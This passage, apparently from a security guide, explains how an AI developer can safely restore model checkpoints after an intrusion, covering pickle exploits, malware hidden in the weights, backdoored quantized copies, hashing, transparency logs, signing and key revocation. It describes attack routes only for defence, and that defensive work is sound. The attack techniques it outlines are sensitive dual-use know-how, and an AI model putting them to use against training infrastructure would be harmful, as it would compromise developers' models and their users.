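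The researchers designed these attacks to evade scanners, so the figures do not show how often scanners miss ordinary malware. But an intruder who prepares an implant for a later restore has good reason to test it against the public scanners first. Scanner warnings are worth investigating, but a clean scan is not enough reason to load a file on the rebuilt cluster. ModelTracer did well, but it has to run the file, so it needs an isolated machine too.

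### Other parts of a restore that run code

A model with an unusual design often comes with its own Python code, which the loading software imports before it reads any weights. Digregorio and colleagues describe how PyTorch Hub, a tool for fetching shared models, uses a script from the model's code repository to set up the model. If the developer restores such a script along with the weights, converting the weights to safetensors leaves the script unchanged.

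Datasets can include programs as well. A loading script may download files, unpack them and put the text into a standard form, and a developer may run it on many machines at once. Configuration files sometimes contain templates, which software fills in with values. Many language models have a template that arranges a conversation into a single piece of text. Some template languages can perform calculations and call functions, so a malicious template may be able to run commands if the software does not confine it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's July 2026 intrusion began with a malicious dataset and involved both a loading script and a template.

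Notebooks, the documents in which researchers mix code with notes and results, are another risk. The code in a notebook normally runs only when someone tells it to, but the service that hosts the notebook may run a start-up script automatically. Hawkins shows an attacker adding such a script to a notebook on Amazon's cloud, and it ran with full administrator rights as soon as the notebook restarted. In another of his cases, a notebook contained a model-tracking server's password in plain text.

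The developer can avoid most of this risk by restoring only the data at first. Staff can open text and tables in a newly installed standard reader with loading scripts disabled. They can read old scripts, templates and notebooks as plain text, and leave start-up scripts out of the rebuilt services until someone has reviewed them.

### Malware hidden in the weights

An intruder can also hide a program in a model's weights. The last few binary digits of a 32-bit weight have almost no effect on the model, so someone can overwrite them with pieces of a file. Two research projects, EvilModel and MaleficNet, demonstrated ways of hiding malware in a network's weights. One bit from each of a trillion weights would hold 125 GB, far more than malware normally needs.

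The hidden program cannot start by itself. When software loads a model, it copies the weights into memory as numbers, which the GPU multiplies and adds but does not run as instructions. A separate program, the extractor, has to collect the right digits, put them back in order and run the result. It could be in the pickle part of the same checkpoint, in the training code or in an implant elsewhere on the machine. The developer should concentrate on finding and removing code that could act as an extractor, because without one the hidden program only alters the weights slightly.

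### Converting an old checkpoint safely

The developer can make an old pickle checkpoint much safer to use by copying its tensors into a data-only format. The conversion itself is risky, since it involves opening the suspect file. The Hacker News reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to hijack an online safetensors conversion service by sending it a malicious model. A careful procedure would be:

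1. Make a read-only copy of the checkpoint and compute its hash before opening it. If the hash differs from the one in the registry, keep the file for investigators and look for another copy.
2. Build a temporary machine in the clean recovery environment, with current versions of Python and PyTorch from their official sources. Give it no credentials, no network connection and no means of changing the backup store.
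3. List the functions the file names, without loading it. PyTorch has a tool for this, `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint`, which reports any that weights-only loading would not permit. It can miss types that the file builds while loading, so an empty list is not proof that the file is safe.
4. Load the file in weights-only mode. If this fails, find out which function caused the failure and permit it only after reviewing its code, using a copy from outside the old network.
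5. Write the weights and the optimizer's tensors to safetensors files. Write the step count, dataset position and other small values to a plain text format such as JSON, because the run cannot resume properly without them.
6. Move the new files to a second clean machine that has never opened the pickle file. Check there that the tensors have the expected names, shapes and number types, then compute new hashes and record them in the registry beside the old one. Erase the first machine.

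The second machine is needed because malicious code on the first could alter the tensors during conversion or report false hashes. The second machine can also compare the new files with the original tensor data, which can be read from a normal PyTorch archive without running the pickle part. This comparison is particularly important if a checkpoint opens only with the restriction switched off, because staff should then assume that any code in the file has run and that the first machine is compromised.

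A machine reading 1 GB per second would take about four hours to read one of the hypothetical developer's 14 TB checkpoints. Several machines can share the work because each checkpoint is split into many shards. Converting one or two candidate checkpoints is therefore practical, and the other old checkpoints can stay unopened in storage.

The procedure removes the pickle instructions and any code they contained, but it doesn't change the weights or optimizer state. If the intruder altered the weights on day 45, the safetensors copy will have the same alterations, and its new hash will match the altered weights.

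## What does a matching hash prove?

When a restored file's hash matches a trustworthy record, the file is almost certainly byte-for-byte identical to the one whose hash was recorded. The match doesn't show that the file was clean at that time, because an intruder could already have corrupted it.

This conclusion relies on second-preimage resistance, which NIST's *Hash Functions* defines as the infeasibility of finding a second input with the same hash as a specified first one. In the hypothetical run, the first input is the real day-39 checkpoint, and the second would be a tampered version. NIST puts SHA-256's strength against this attack at 256 − log₂(n/512) bits, where n is the file's length in bits. For a 14 TB file that is about 218 bits, so the intruder would need roughly 2²¹⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

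A different property, collision resistance, matters if the intruder can choose both files. An intruder could prepare a harmless dataset file and a harmful one with the same hash, let the developer record the harmless one, and swap them later. Finding such a pair is much easier than matching a file that already exists. NIST rates the collision resistance of SHA-256 at 128 bits, which is still infeasible to break, but rates the older SHA-1 at less than 80. Anyone can now produce such pairs for MD5, which is older still. New records should therefore use SHA-256 or another current function. An old MD5 record is still useful for a file that the developer made before the intruder arrived, because nobody has found a practical way to make another file match an existing file's MD5 hash.

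A matching hash supports only an integrity claim, which ties a model to a digest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes this from a provenance claim, which ties the model to the process and inputs that produced it, and from claims about other properties, such as a benchmark score.

### Accidental damage and deliberate change

Ordinary checksums are good at catching accidental corruption by disks and networks. CRC-32, a common checksum, is a 32-bit number calculated from a file. The ZIP format that PyTorch normally uses for checkpoints has a field for the CRC-32 of each file inside. A random error has about one chance in four billion of leaving the CRC-32 unchanged. But an intruder who alters a file can easily calculate four extra bytes that restore the original CRC-32. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security incidents,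 warned in 2003 that timestamps and file sizes are also not always enough to tell whether someone has modified a file.

A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 detects both accidental and deliberate changes but does not distinguish between them. A mismatch could come from a failing disk or an interrupted copy, so it isn't proof of an attack. Staff can sometimes learn more by comparing the file with another copy. A missing final section looks like an interrupted transfer, while a clean change confined to one tensor looks deliberate. Because an intruder could imitate ordinary damage, the developer should replace the file in either case and keep the bad copy for investigators.

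### Manifests and Merkle trees

Hashing each part of a 14 TB checkpoint separately and listing the hashes in a manifest is more useful than computing a single hash of the whole checkpoint, because the developer can then tell which part failed to match. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a tool that writes the path and hash of every file in a model to a manifest, which the developer then signs. Signing each file separately would be weaker, because an intruder could combine genuine files from different versions and every signature would still verify.

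A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one short value, the root, which depends on all of them. Suppose a file has four pieces, A, B, C and D:

1. The software hashes each piece, which gives four "leaf" hashes: a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the result to get ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
3. It joins ab to cd and hashes the result to get the root.

Someone who trusts the root and receives piece C can verify it without seeing the other pieces. They need only two extra hashes, d and ab. They hash C, combine that hash with d, combine the result with ab, and check whether the final hash matches the root.

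The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the number of pieces. If the developer divides its 14 TB checkpoint into 1 GB pieces, the tree has about 14,000 leaves. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, and 14,000 lies between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴, so checking any piece against the root requires at most 14 extra hashes. At 32 bytes each, they total at most 448 bytes.

*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, has the software put a byte of value 0 in front of each piece before hashing it, and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an intruder could join hashes a and b and present the resulting 64 bytes as a piece of the file. A tree built from that false piece would have the same root as the real one.

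For 14,000 pieces, a plain manifest works nearly as well as a tree. The complete list of hashes is only 448 KB, so the developer can keep it all and record one hash of the list. Trees are more useful when the pieces are small. Dividing the same checkpoint into 4 KB blocks would produce about 3.4 billion hashes, or 109 GB, and a machine that needed only a few blocks would have to read the whole list before it could verify them.

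### How long hashing takes

SHA-256 must process each file from start to finish, because each step uses the result of the one before. Biggers (2024), in *Optimize dm-verity and fsverity using multibuffer hashing*, a proposed change to Linux, calls most such functions "inherently serialized". He notes that many modern processors can hash two messages of equal length in about the time they take for one, if the software interleaves the work. Many processor cores can also hash separate pieces at once, while a single 14 TB hash would have to run on one core.

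A rate of 2 GB/s for one stream is slightly high for an ordinary server. In *openssl_dp-st*, an OpenBenchmarking result, a 16-core AMD EPYC 9124 computed SHA-256 at 25.87 GB/s, or about 1.6 GB/s per core.

| Hashing rate | One 14 TB checkpoint | All 60 checkpoints (840 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| One stream at 2 GB/s | 1 hour 57 minutes | 4.9 days |
| The 16-core processor at 25.87 GB/s | 9 minutes | 9 hours |
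| A hundred streams at 2 GB/s each | 70 seconds | 70 minutes |

At 1.6 GB/s, the single stream would take 2.4 hours and the hundred streams about 87 seconds. In notes on training storage, Lockwood estimates checkpoints at 16 bytes per parameter instead of 14, which would make all these times about 14% longer.

The developer should check which processors its recovery machines have. The Eclectic Light Company's *Intel Macs can be much slower computing SHA-256 hashes* (2025) found that a recent Apple chip hashed files more than six times as fast as a 2019 Intel laptop, probably because the Apple chip has built-in instructions for SHA-256 and the Intel chip does not. Such differences may help explain why published estimates vary. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, say that hashing a model of nearly 1 TB on ordinary processors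 can take more than "tens of minutes", while a single core of the AMD chip would need about ten minutes.

Storage speed is often the tighter limit, since a hundred streams at 2 GB/s need 200 GB/s in total. A large training cluster's storage can supply this. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports that 384 servers loaded a 13.8 TB checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model at up to 1 TB/s. Backup storage may be far slower. If it delivered 10 GB/s, reading the same checkpoint would take 23 minutes, however many processors hashed it.

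Hashing takes the least extra work when the cluster saves the checkpoint, because the data is already in memory. If 3,072 processes each write a shard of about 4.6 GB, each could hash its own shard in roughly three seconds, which is too little time to justify saving checkpoints without recording their hashes.

### Where to keep the hashes

An intruder who can replace a file can usually replace a hash stored next to it. On 20 February 2016, attackers changed download links on the website of Linux Mint, a free operating system, to point to a version with a backdoor. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* (2016) reports that they also changed the checksum on the website, so the malicious version passed the check. Hundreds of people downloaded it, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *Hacked Linux Mint*. The attack did not affect copies shared by BitTorrent, where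 the data was already spread among many users' computers. The attackers also had not obtained the developers' signing keys.

A hash registry is meant to keep the record out of the intruder's reach. The simplest version is a separate account, ideally with a different cloud provider, where the training cluster can add records but cannot change or delete them. This would stop an intruder who controls only the cluster, but not one who also steals the registry administrator's password, which is a realistic possibility after three weeks inside the company.

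Write-once (immutable) storage removes most of that risk by rejecting any change or deletion until a set date, even from an administrator. TechTarget's *Verify backup data integrity to reduce recovery risks* reports that insurers increasingly ask whether an attacker with administrative access could modify or delete a company's backups. Some services offer a weaker lock that privileged accounts can lift, and a lock can also expire too soon. If the developer locked the day-39 record for 14 days, the lock would end on day 53, while the intruder still had access. The lock should last for the whole run and several months after.

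Many services also let someone save a new version of a locked file under the same name. The original survives, but a program that requests the latest version receives the new one, so the recovery team should look at every version, starting from the oldest.

Paper is also write-once storage. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters long, so all 60 daily roots fit on two printed pages. An employee can print each day's root and file it in a locked cabinet, where no remote intruder can edit it. Checking a root against paper is slow, but the developer needs to do it for only one or two checkpoints.

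### Transparency logs and their proofs

Write-once storage still requires trust in the company that runs it. A transparency log reduces the need for trust by letting outsiders detect changes to old records. The log is a list that its operator can only add to. The operator periodically publishes a signed "tree head" containing the number of entries and the root of a Merkle tree built from them. Laurie and colleagues designed their log for website certificates but point out that the mechanism works for any kind of data. An AI developer could log the Merkle root of each day's checkpoint, which would reveal when it saved a checkpoint but nothing useful about the weights.

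The log can produce two kinds of proof. The first, an inclusion proof, shows that a particular record is among the entries under a particular tree head. It works like the check on piece C, with the log's records in place of the pieces of a file. The recovery team can use it to reject a forged record from an intruder that was never in the log. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains at most 20 hashes.

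A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with the same entries, in the same order, as an older version, so nobody can quietly rewrite or delete an old record. Suppose an auditor keeps the tree head from day 45, and on day 50 the intruder takes over the log and changes the day-39 record. The change alters the root hash of the entries through day 45, so the log can no longer produce a valid proof connecting the auditor's tree head to the new one. This check works only if someone kept an old tree head outside the wiped cluster. Otherwise, the intruder could build a new log from scratch, and its consistency proofs would be valid.

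A dishonest log operator can also keep two versions of the log, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. In the hypothetical run, the auditor would keep seeing the original day-39 record while the recovery team saw the altered one. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the solution outside their specification.

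Outside witnesses are one solution. A witness is an organization that remembers the last tree head it saw, requests a consistency proof from the log when a new one appears, and countersigns the new tree head only if the proof is valid. The recovery team then rejects any tree head without enough countersignatures. If the team requires four countersignatures from five witnesses, an intruder would have to control four witnesses to rewrite a record that all five have already seen. Showing two versions of a new record would take eight countersignatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both versions, which an honest witness would not do.

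Public logs for model signatures already exist. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, recommends recording signatures in such a log so that a company can notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name. This works only if someone monitors the log. The log also doesn't check whether its records are true, so an intruder who controls the cluster when it saves a checkpoint can have a hash of corrupted weights recorded and protected from tampering.

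A developer with one training run can get most of the protection from write-once storage in a separate account and a daily root sent to a few outside organizations. A witnessed log makes more sense for a developer that must convince others, such as customers or regulators, or that worries about its own administrators.

### How a hash check can go wrong

An intruder who cannot edit the original record may still be able to add a second one. On day 50, for example, they could replace the day-39 checkpoint and use the cluster's access to submit a record for the replacement. The registry would then contain two records for day 39, and both would appear genuine. The remedy is to accept only the earliest record for each checkpoint and treat any later one as a warning. In this example, an alert on day 50 could have exposed the intruder 11 days before the wipe.

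The intruder could also replace the files labelled day 60 with genuine files from day 39, and each would still match a hash in the registry. Restoring the older checkpoint would mostly waste three weeks of training. An older dataset could bring back poisoned documents that the developer had removed, and an older container could reintroduce a security flaw. To prevent this, each manifest should include the name of the run, the step number, the date and the hash of the previous manifest. Staff should compare each file with the record for the exact version they intend to restore, and they should get the latest version number from the registry rather than from a label in the backup store.

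A program that checks only the files listed in a manifest will overlook extra ones. If the intruder adds a Python script to a checkpoint's folder, every listed file will still match, and the loading software may run the script. A program that instead hashes whatever is in the folder and looks up each result will overlook missing files. The checking program should therefore confirm that every listed file is present and matches, and reject any unlisted file. Red Hat demonstrates the check for missing files by deleting one configuration file from a signed model, after which verification fails.

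Files can also go missing before anyone makes the manifest. TechTarget describes a full restore at a healthcare analytics company in which every job reported success, although some records from an outside tool were incomplete. Hashes computed from the incomplete copy would have matched. To catch such gaps, the developer can have the training software list the shards it is supposed to write, then compare that list with what reached storage.

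A correct check no longer holds if the file changes before the training software loads it. Security specialists call exploiting this gap a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. Spoczynski and Melara note that processors usually hash a model before it moves to the GPUs, so anyone with access to the memory or the connection in between could alter it after the check. Slow verification makes the problem worse because developers are tempted to store a "verified" result and reuse it later.

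One remedy is to check each piece whenever a program reads it. The Linux feature fs-verity does this by making a file read-only and building a Merkle tree over its blocks. Linux then checks each block against the tree as it reads it from disk, and reports an error if they differ. *fsverity* (Biggers, 2025), a later version of his proposal, reports that data not already in memory was read roughly 35% faster when Linux hashed two blocks at a time. The developer still has to compare the root of the file's tree with the outside registry, and an intruder who controls Linux itself can switch the checks off.

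Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing the model on the GPUs that will use it, which would shorten the gap further. Their software can already do the hashing, but protecting the check from tampering depends on security hardware that connects the processor and GPU, which they describe as a future capability. For now, the hypothetical developer can keep the rebuilt cluster free of outside connections and have each machine copy its shards to a local disk, hash them there and load them immediately.

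The last failure is computing the hash too late. Suppose the developer sets up its first registry on day 55 and hashes all its existing checkpoints. A match with the record for the day 39 checkpoint then proves only that the file has not changed since day 55, and by then the intruder has had 15 days to alter it. A routine job that "repairs" mismatches by recording the new hash causes the same problem. Each record should show when the registry received it, using the registry's own clock, and no automatic process should replace a record.

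Computing the hash in the training process, before the data reaches storage, leaves the least time for tampering. The hash will not reveal changes the intruder had already made to the weights in memory or the training code.

### Checking files without an earlier record

A developer that kept no hashes can look for copies the intruder could not reach. The Free Software Foundation did this in 2003, after finding that an intruder had controlled the server that distributed the GNU project's software. The foundation's *Statement Regarding GNU FTP Site Hack* (Help Net Security, 2003) dates the break-in to March and its discovery to the last week of July. Staff put a replacement machine online on 2 August and began comparing every source file with a known good checksum before restoring it.

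The foundation published a signed list of these checksums and explained why it believed each one. Files uploaded since early 2003 were the hardest to check, because the intruder could in theory have altered the backups from that period too. The foundation listed the files it had not yet verified and asked the maintainers of each program for trusted checksums. It also asked the public for help, according to *FSF FTP Site Cracked, Looking for MD5 Sums* (landley, 2003), a post on the technology site Slashdot. CERT/CC asked sites that mirrored the software to check their copies.

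Every file the foundation had checked by the time of its statement was clean, and searches for common kinds of malicious code found nothing. The foundation still held back the remaining files until someone could confirm their checksums. For a second, lower-priority download site, it decided to restore only the files that were easy to confirm. An AI developer could likewise restore only the old experiments that are easy to confirm and concentrate on what the current run needs.

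The GNU project had an advantage in that thousands of people had already downloaded its files. An AI developer is in a similar position only for material it obtained from others or released itself:

- **Published copies and mirrors.** These can confirm public datasets, open-source libraries and any models the developer has released. A mirror that automatically copies the developer's server may have copied the tampering too, so the date of its copy matters.
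- **Partners' copies.** A cloud company, customer or outside tester may have received a version of the model. They can compute the hash themselves and send only that, which avoids moving terabytes of data.
- **Offline media.** Tapes and unplugged disks are good evidence if someone disconnected them before the intruder arrived. Staff should attach them only to a clean machine, in read-only mode.
- **Old transfer and storage logs.** Some storage services calculate a checksum when they receive a file and keep it in their own records. A weak checksum from day 39 can be more informative than a SHA-256 hash from day 61.

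A partner's copy may contain the same weights in a different file format, so the file hashes will differ even if nobody has tampered with the weights. The developer then has to compare the tensors themselves. For example, a partner might have 2 TB of 16-bit weights from day 39. The developer can round its 32-bit master weights to 16 bits by the same method and compare the results with the partner's copy. A match would confirm the rounded values, but not the digits that rounding discards or the 8 TB of Adam's averages, which the partner never received.

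Most checkpoints from the middle of a run will have no outside copy. Two matching internal copies are some evidence of integrity if different people administered them, since an intruder would have had to change both in the same way. If one account could write to both, the match adds very little evidence.

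## How are checkpoints signed, and what if the key was stolen?

A signature identifies who controlled a file at the time of signing, as NIST (2018) explains in a bulletin on code signing. With hashes alone, the developer must keep the whole record of past checkpoints out of the intruder's reach. If the manifests are signed, even an intruder who can edit all of them cannot make an altered one verify without using the private key. The recovery team then needs only a trustworthy copy of the public key, which is short enough to print. However, the cluster needs a way to obtain a signature whenever it saves a checkpoint, and an intruder in the cluster may be able to obtain one the same way.

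### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for signing models of any type or size. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, and the four write from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The software signs a model in five steps:

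1. It hashes every file in the model's folder. It can divide large files into pieces and hash these separately.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It writes the manifest as a statement in the in-toto format, a standard way of making claims about software. The statement names the type of claim and has room for other details, such as a description of the model.
4. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an "envelope".
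5. It puts the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a single file that also holds what a verifier needs, such as a certificate or proof that a transparency log recorded the signature.

The bundle is stored beside the model, and the model's own files do not change. To verify the model, the software first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

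The verifier also has to specify whose signature to accept. An intruder who signs with their own key, as in the Ivanti attacks, can produce an internally consistent bundle, so the recovery team must get the expected key or identity from a source other than the bundle.

A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a developer signs the weights but leaves templates and configuration files unsigned. Signing the whole release, and verifying all of it when the model runs, would prevent that attack. The manifest for a checkpoint saved mid-run should cover everything needed to resume training.

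### Long-lived keys and short-lived identities

The format supports several kinds of key. They differ mainly in how a verifier knows whose key it is and in what a thief could take.

| Method | How the verifier knows whose key it is | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The signer gave the verifier the public key in advance | The private key, which works until verifiers stop accepting it |
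| Long-lived certificate | An authority vouches for the key, typically for years | The private key, which works until the certificate expires or the authority revokes it |
| Sigstore's short-lived certificate | An authority vouches for a new key each time, naming the account or job that asked | Access to that account or job, which allows new signatures until someone cuts it off |

Sigstore's "keyless" method signs with a temporary private key. A training job first gets a token from an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, showing which account or automated job it is. It creates a new pair of keys in memory and sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority returns a certificate that links the public key to the job's identity. Sigstore says this certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. The job signs the manifest, records the signature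 in a transparency log and discards the private key. A verifier can check the signature years later by confirming that the log received it while the certificate was valid.

The method avoids having to keep a private key secret for years and sign everything again before the certificate expires, two tasks that Sigstore's *Security Model* associates with long-lived certificates. But an intruder who takes over an account can keep requesting new certificates. Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends a second login factor for human signers and monitoring the log for signatures they did not make. Monitoring matters more for automated training jobs because they cannot tap a security key.

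A developer that wants to keep its signing records private can use its own copy of Sigstore. It should run this copy outside the training network, or the intruder might reach the certificate authority and the log along with the cluster.

### Releases and intermediate checkpoints

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. The signature on one of its examples, a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, shows that NVIDIA published the copy but not who trained the model.

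OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signed each model during upload using the uploader's identity. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Signature verification* calls this an experimental feature. Checking signatures is less advanced than signing, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that verification is still a manual step when servers download models to run them.

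All three companies describe signing finished models. No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it signs intermediate checkpoints, though some may do so privately. In the hypothetical run, a developer that signed only its releases would have signed none of the run's checkpoints by day 61.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication. Sigstore's developers want training software to automatically sign every model it saves, including intermediate checkpoints. This would add little work if the cluster already hashes its checkpoints, because the signature covers only the short manifest.

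### When the intruder controls the job that signs

An intruder can get a bad checkpoint signed without stealing the key. If they alter the weights in memory on day 45, the training job, which has permission to sign, requests its daily signature as usual and gets a valid one.

Something similar happened to ordinary software on 11 May 2026, in an attack called Mini Shai-Hulud. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software build systems, describes the attack. TanStack, a family of open-source programming tools, published new versions through an automated GitHub job. The attacker proposed a code change, and a badly configured workflow ran the attacker's code inside the trusted repository. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of reusable files, which the release job later loaded. The attacker's code then ran inside the release job, read the job's identity token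 from memory and published 84 malicious package files.

The packages had valid signatures and provenance records that correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so a rule accepting only packages from that workflow would have let them through. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

A training cluster may have similar weak points, since its jobs often share stores of compiled code, container layers and prepared data. An intruder who alters a shared store could affect a job they cannot log in to directly.

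### Limiting what a compromised job can sign

A hardware security module is a device that makes signatures without releasing its private key, which protects the key from being copied. However, an intruder who controls a computer with permission to use the module can still obtain signatures. In 2012 Adobe found two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures. iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware* reports that the private key had never left its hardware module. According to Adobe's account in The Next Web (2012), the intruders had reached a build server and requested signatures in the same way as for genuine software. Because the module kept them from copying the key, they could not continue signing once they lost access to Adobe's systems.

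A separate signing service can apply its own rules, such as accepting one checkpoint a day, requiring the expected step number and refusing to sign a second version of an old checkpoint. On day 50 it would then reject the intruder's replacement for the day-39 checkpoint, but it would still sign the altered day-45 checkpoint because that came from the right job at the right time.

Separating the signing service from the job works only if code in the job cannot reach the service's signing credentials. SLSA requires this at Level 3, and also requires that one build cannot plant files in another's cache. According to SLSA, a platform that met these requirements would have blocked the route used against TanStack. The system that built the malicious packages did not meet Level 3, although some reports had said the packages had Level 3 records.

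NIST's *Security Considerations for Code Signing* suggests that two or more trusted people may need to approve a signature. This suits a software release better than a daily checkpoint, because nobody can tell whether 14 TB of weights are sound by looking at them. After a few weeks, the approvers would probably sign off on checkpoints out of habit. It is better to have them review changes to the run, such as new code, a new dataset or a new signing identity, and let the signing service sign routine checkpoints automatically.

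The Update Framework, a design for distributing software securely, applies a threshold to the most important keys. Sigstore uses the framework to tell users which of its keys to trust. Sigstore's *Threat Model* describes five offline root keys, three of which must sign any new top-level key. An intruder who steals two root keys therefore cannot add their own key. But offline keys are too slow for daily signing, so some online key or identity still has to sign the checkpoints, and an intruder can misuse it. The threshold protects the list of trusted keys, which the developer will need when it replaces a stolen key.

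*DiVerify* (2024) proposes a threshold for identity checks as well, so that one compromised identity provider would not be enough to obtain a signature. An intruder inside a training job could still obtain one if the job can pass all the checks by itself.

Simple monitoring could also help. Both TanStack jobs that published malicious packages ended in failure, and SLSA says that an alert for failed jobs that had published packages would have caught the attack within minutes. An AI developer could compare each signature with the cluster's job schedule and investigate any from a crashed or unscheduled job.

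### What a provenance record adds

A plain signature covers the files in the checkpoint, while a provenance record also covers how the developer made it. For the day-45 checkpoint, a useful record would name:

- the hash of its parent, the day-44 checkpoint;
- the exact version of the training code, ideally one with signed commits;
- the hashes of the container and the configuration;
- the dataset manifest and the range of data that the run read that day;
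- the machines and the job that did the work.

The parent hashes link the checkpoints into a chain. If investigators learn that a poisoned file entered the dataset on day 47, they can find the first checkpoint that used the file and every checkpoint that descends from that one.

The record is most useful when the intruder tampered with one of the inputs it lists. If the intruder changed the training code in the repository, a genuine record would identify the changed version, and staff could compare it with a trusted copy. But if the intruder altered the program after it had started, or altered the weights in memory, the record would list the correct code and would not show the change. In SLSA's words, "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended."

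Records also have to be quite detailed before someone else can repeat the work. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded collections of quantized models in one popular format. Quantized models are copies that store each weight in fewer bits to run on smaller machines. None of the collections recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings, so none met the paper's standard for reproducing a file exactly.

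They then tried to recreate eight files from four of these collections. Using only the published information, they could not exactly reproduce any file of the most common type. After they supplied one compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each tensor, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on ordinary PC processors and five matched on ARM processors.

Liu and Tsai also point out that someone who makes a backdoored quantized copy can still give it a valid signature. After an intrusion, the developer can avoid this problem by discarding its restored quantized copies and making new ones from a checkpoint it trusts.

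The OMS statement can hold provenance details, but the October 2025 version of the software did not yet put them there. A developer that wants to record them currently has to use other tools and sign the records separately.

### Replacing a stolen key

OpenAI replaced signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. In the first case, a job that signed its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the certificate, but the company treated it as compromised.

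A few weeks later, the attack on TanStack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attackers accessed code repositories, some of which contained signing certificates. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. They were used to sign apps, not model weights, but the recovery raises the same issues.

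Each time, OpenAI arranged for Apple to stop notarizing software signed with the old certificate. Notarization is Apple's check on an app, and Macs block new apps without it by default. OpenAI reviewed all past notarizations, found no unexpected ones, and released its apps with new signatures. It waited about four weeks before fully revoking the old certificate, because revocation would stop users from installing genuine older versions. The hypothetical developer would have less reason to wait, since only its own staff and systems rely on its checkpoint signatures.

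Revoking a key normally makes verifiers reject every signature made with it, including good ones made before the theft. To limit the damage, Adobe set a cutoff date. US-CERT's *Adobe Releases Security Bulletin About Code Signing Certificate* (2012) reports that Adobe would revoke the certificate on 4 October 2012 for all code signed after 10 July, so older signatures could remain valid.

### Why timestamps matter

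A cutoff date works only if the verifier can tell when each signature existed. That requires evidence from someone other than the signer, because a thief with the key can write any date. To get a trusted timestamp, the signer sends a hash of the signature to an outside timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result. An entry in a transparency log can also provide this evidence. Either one shows that the signature existed by a certain time, so a thief who makes a signature on day 50 cannot get a genuine timestamp for day 39.

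Suppose the developer signs each day's checkpoint with a long-lived key and has an outside service timestamp every signature. An intruder enters on day 40, copies the key on day 44 and signs a replacement for the day-39 checkpoint on day 50. After the wipe, the developer revokes the key for everything signed from day 40. It uses the date of entry because investigators can rarely tell exactly when someone copied a key.

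| Checkpoint | Date the signer gave | Outside timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine day 39 | Day 39 | Day 39 | Signature accepted |
| Intruder's replacement for day 39 | Day 39 | Day 50, or none | Signature rejected |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | Day 45 | Signature not enough by itself |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Signature not enough by itself |

The signatures on the first 39 checkpoints remain valid after the revocation. Without timestamps, the developer would have to reject all 60 signatures or risk accepting the intruder's replacement. If investigators later decide that the intruder arrived on day 33, the developer moves the cutoff and loses seven more signatures, but it doesn't have to sign anything again.

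The other 21 checkpoints may still be good, but the developer needs further evidence before using them. Their timestamps still have some value. If the day-45 files match a manifest whose signature has a day-45 timestamp, nobody replaced them with files altered after that day.

The same approach works for Sigstore's short-lived certificates, except that the developer stops accepting the training job's identity instead of a stolen key. The log should contain every signature made under that identity, so an extra one on day 50 would stand out.

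Timestamps are only as reliable as the service that issues them. Sigstore's *Threat Model* notes that someone who controlled its log server could change the recorded times and make a signature created outside a certificate's validity period look valid. To reduce this risk, the developer can get timestamps from two unrelated services, both outside its own network. If the developer has no timestamps, it can instead use a write-once hash registry that recorded when each manifest arrived.

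The recovery could then go in this order:

1. Disable the old key and the training job's identity, and save the signing service's logs for investigators.
2. Compare every signature since the estimated entry date with the job schedule.
3. Create new keys in the clean recovery environment, and have the required number of root keyholders approve them.
4. Give verifiers the new public key and the cutoff date for the old one, through a route that does not depend on the old network.
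5. Verify any earlier checkpoint with the old public key and its timestamp. Then use the new key to sign a record of what staff checked and when.

The record in the last step should not look like an ordinary training signature. If staff simply re-signed every restored checkpoint with the new key, the intruder's files would get new signatures too, and nobody could later tell which files the developer had verified.

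### Does signing give false assurance?

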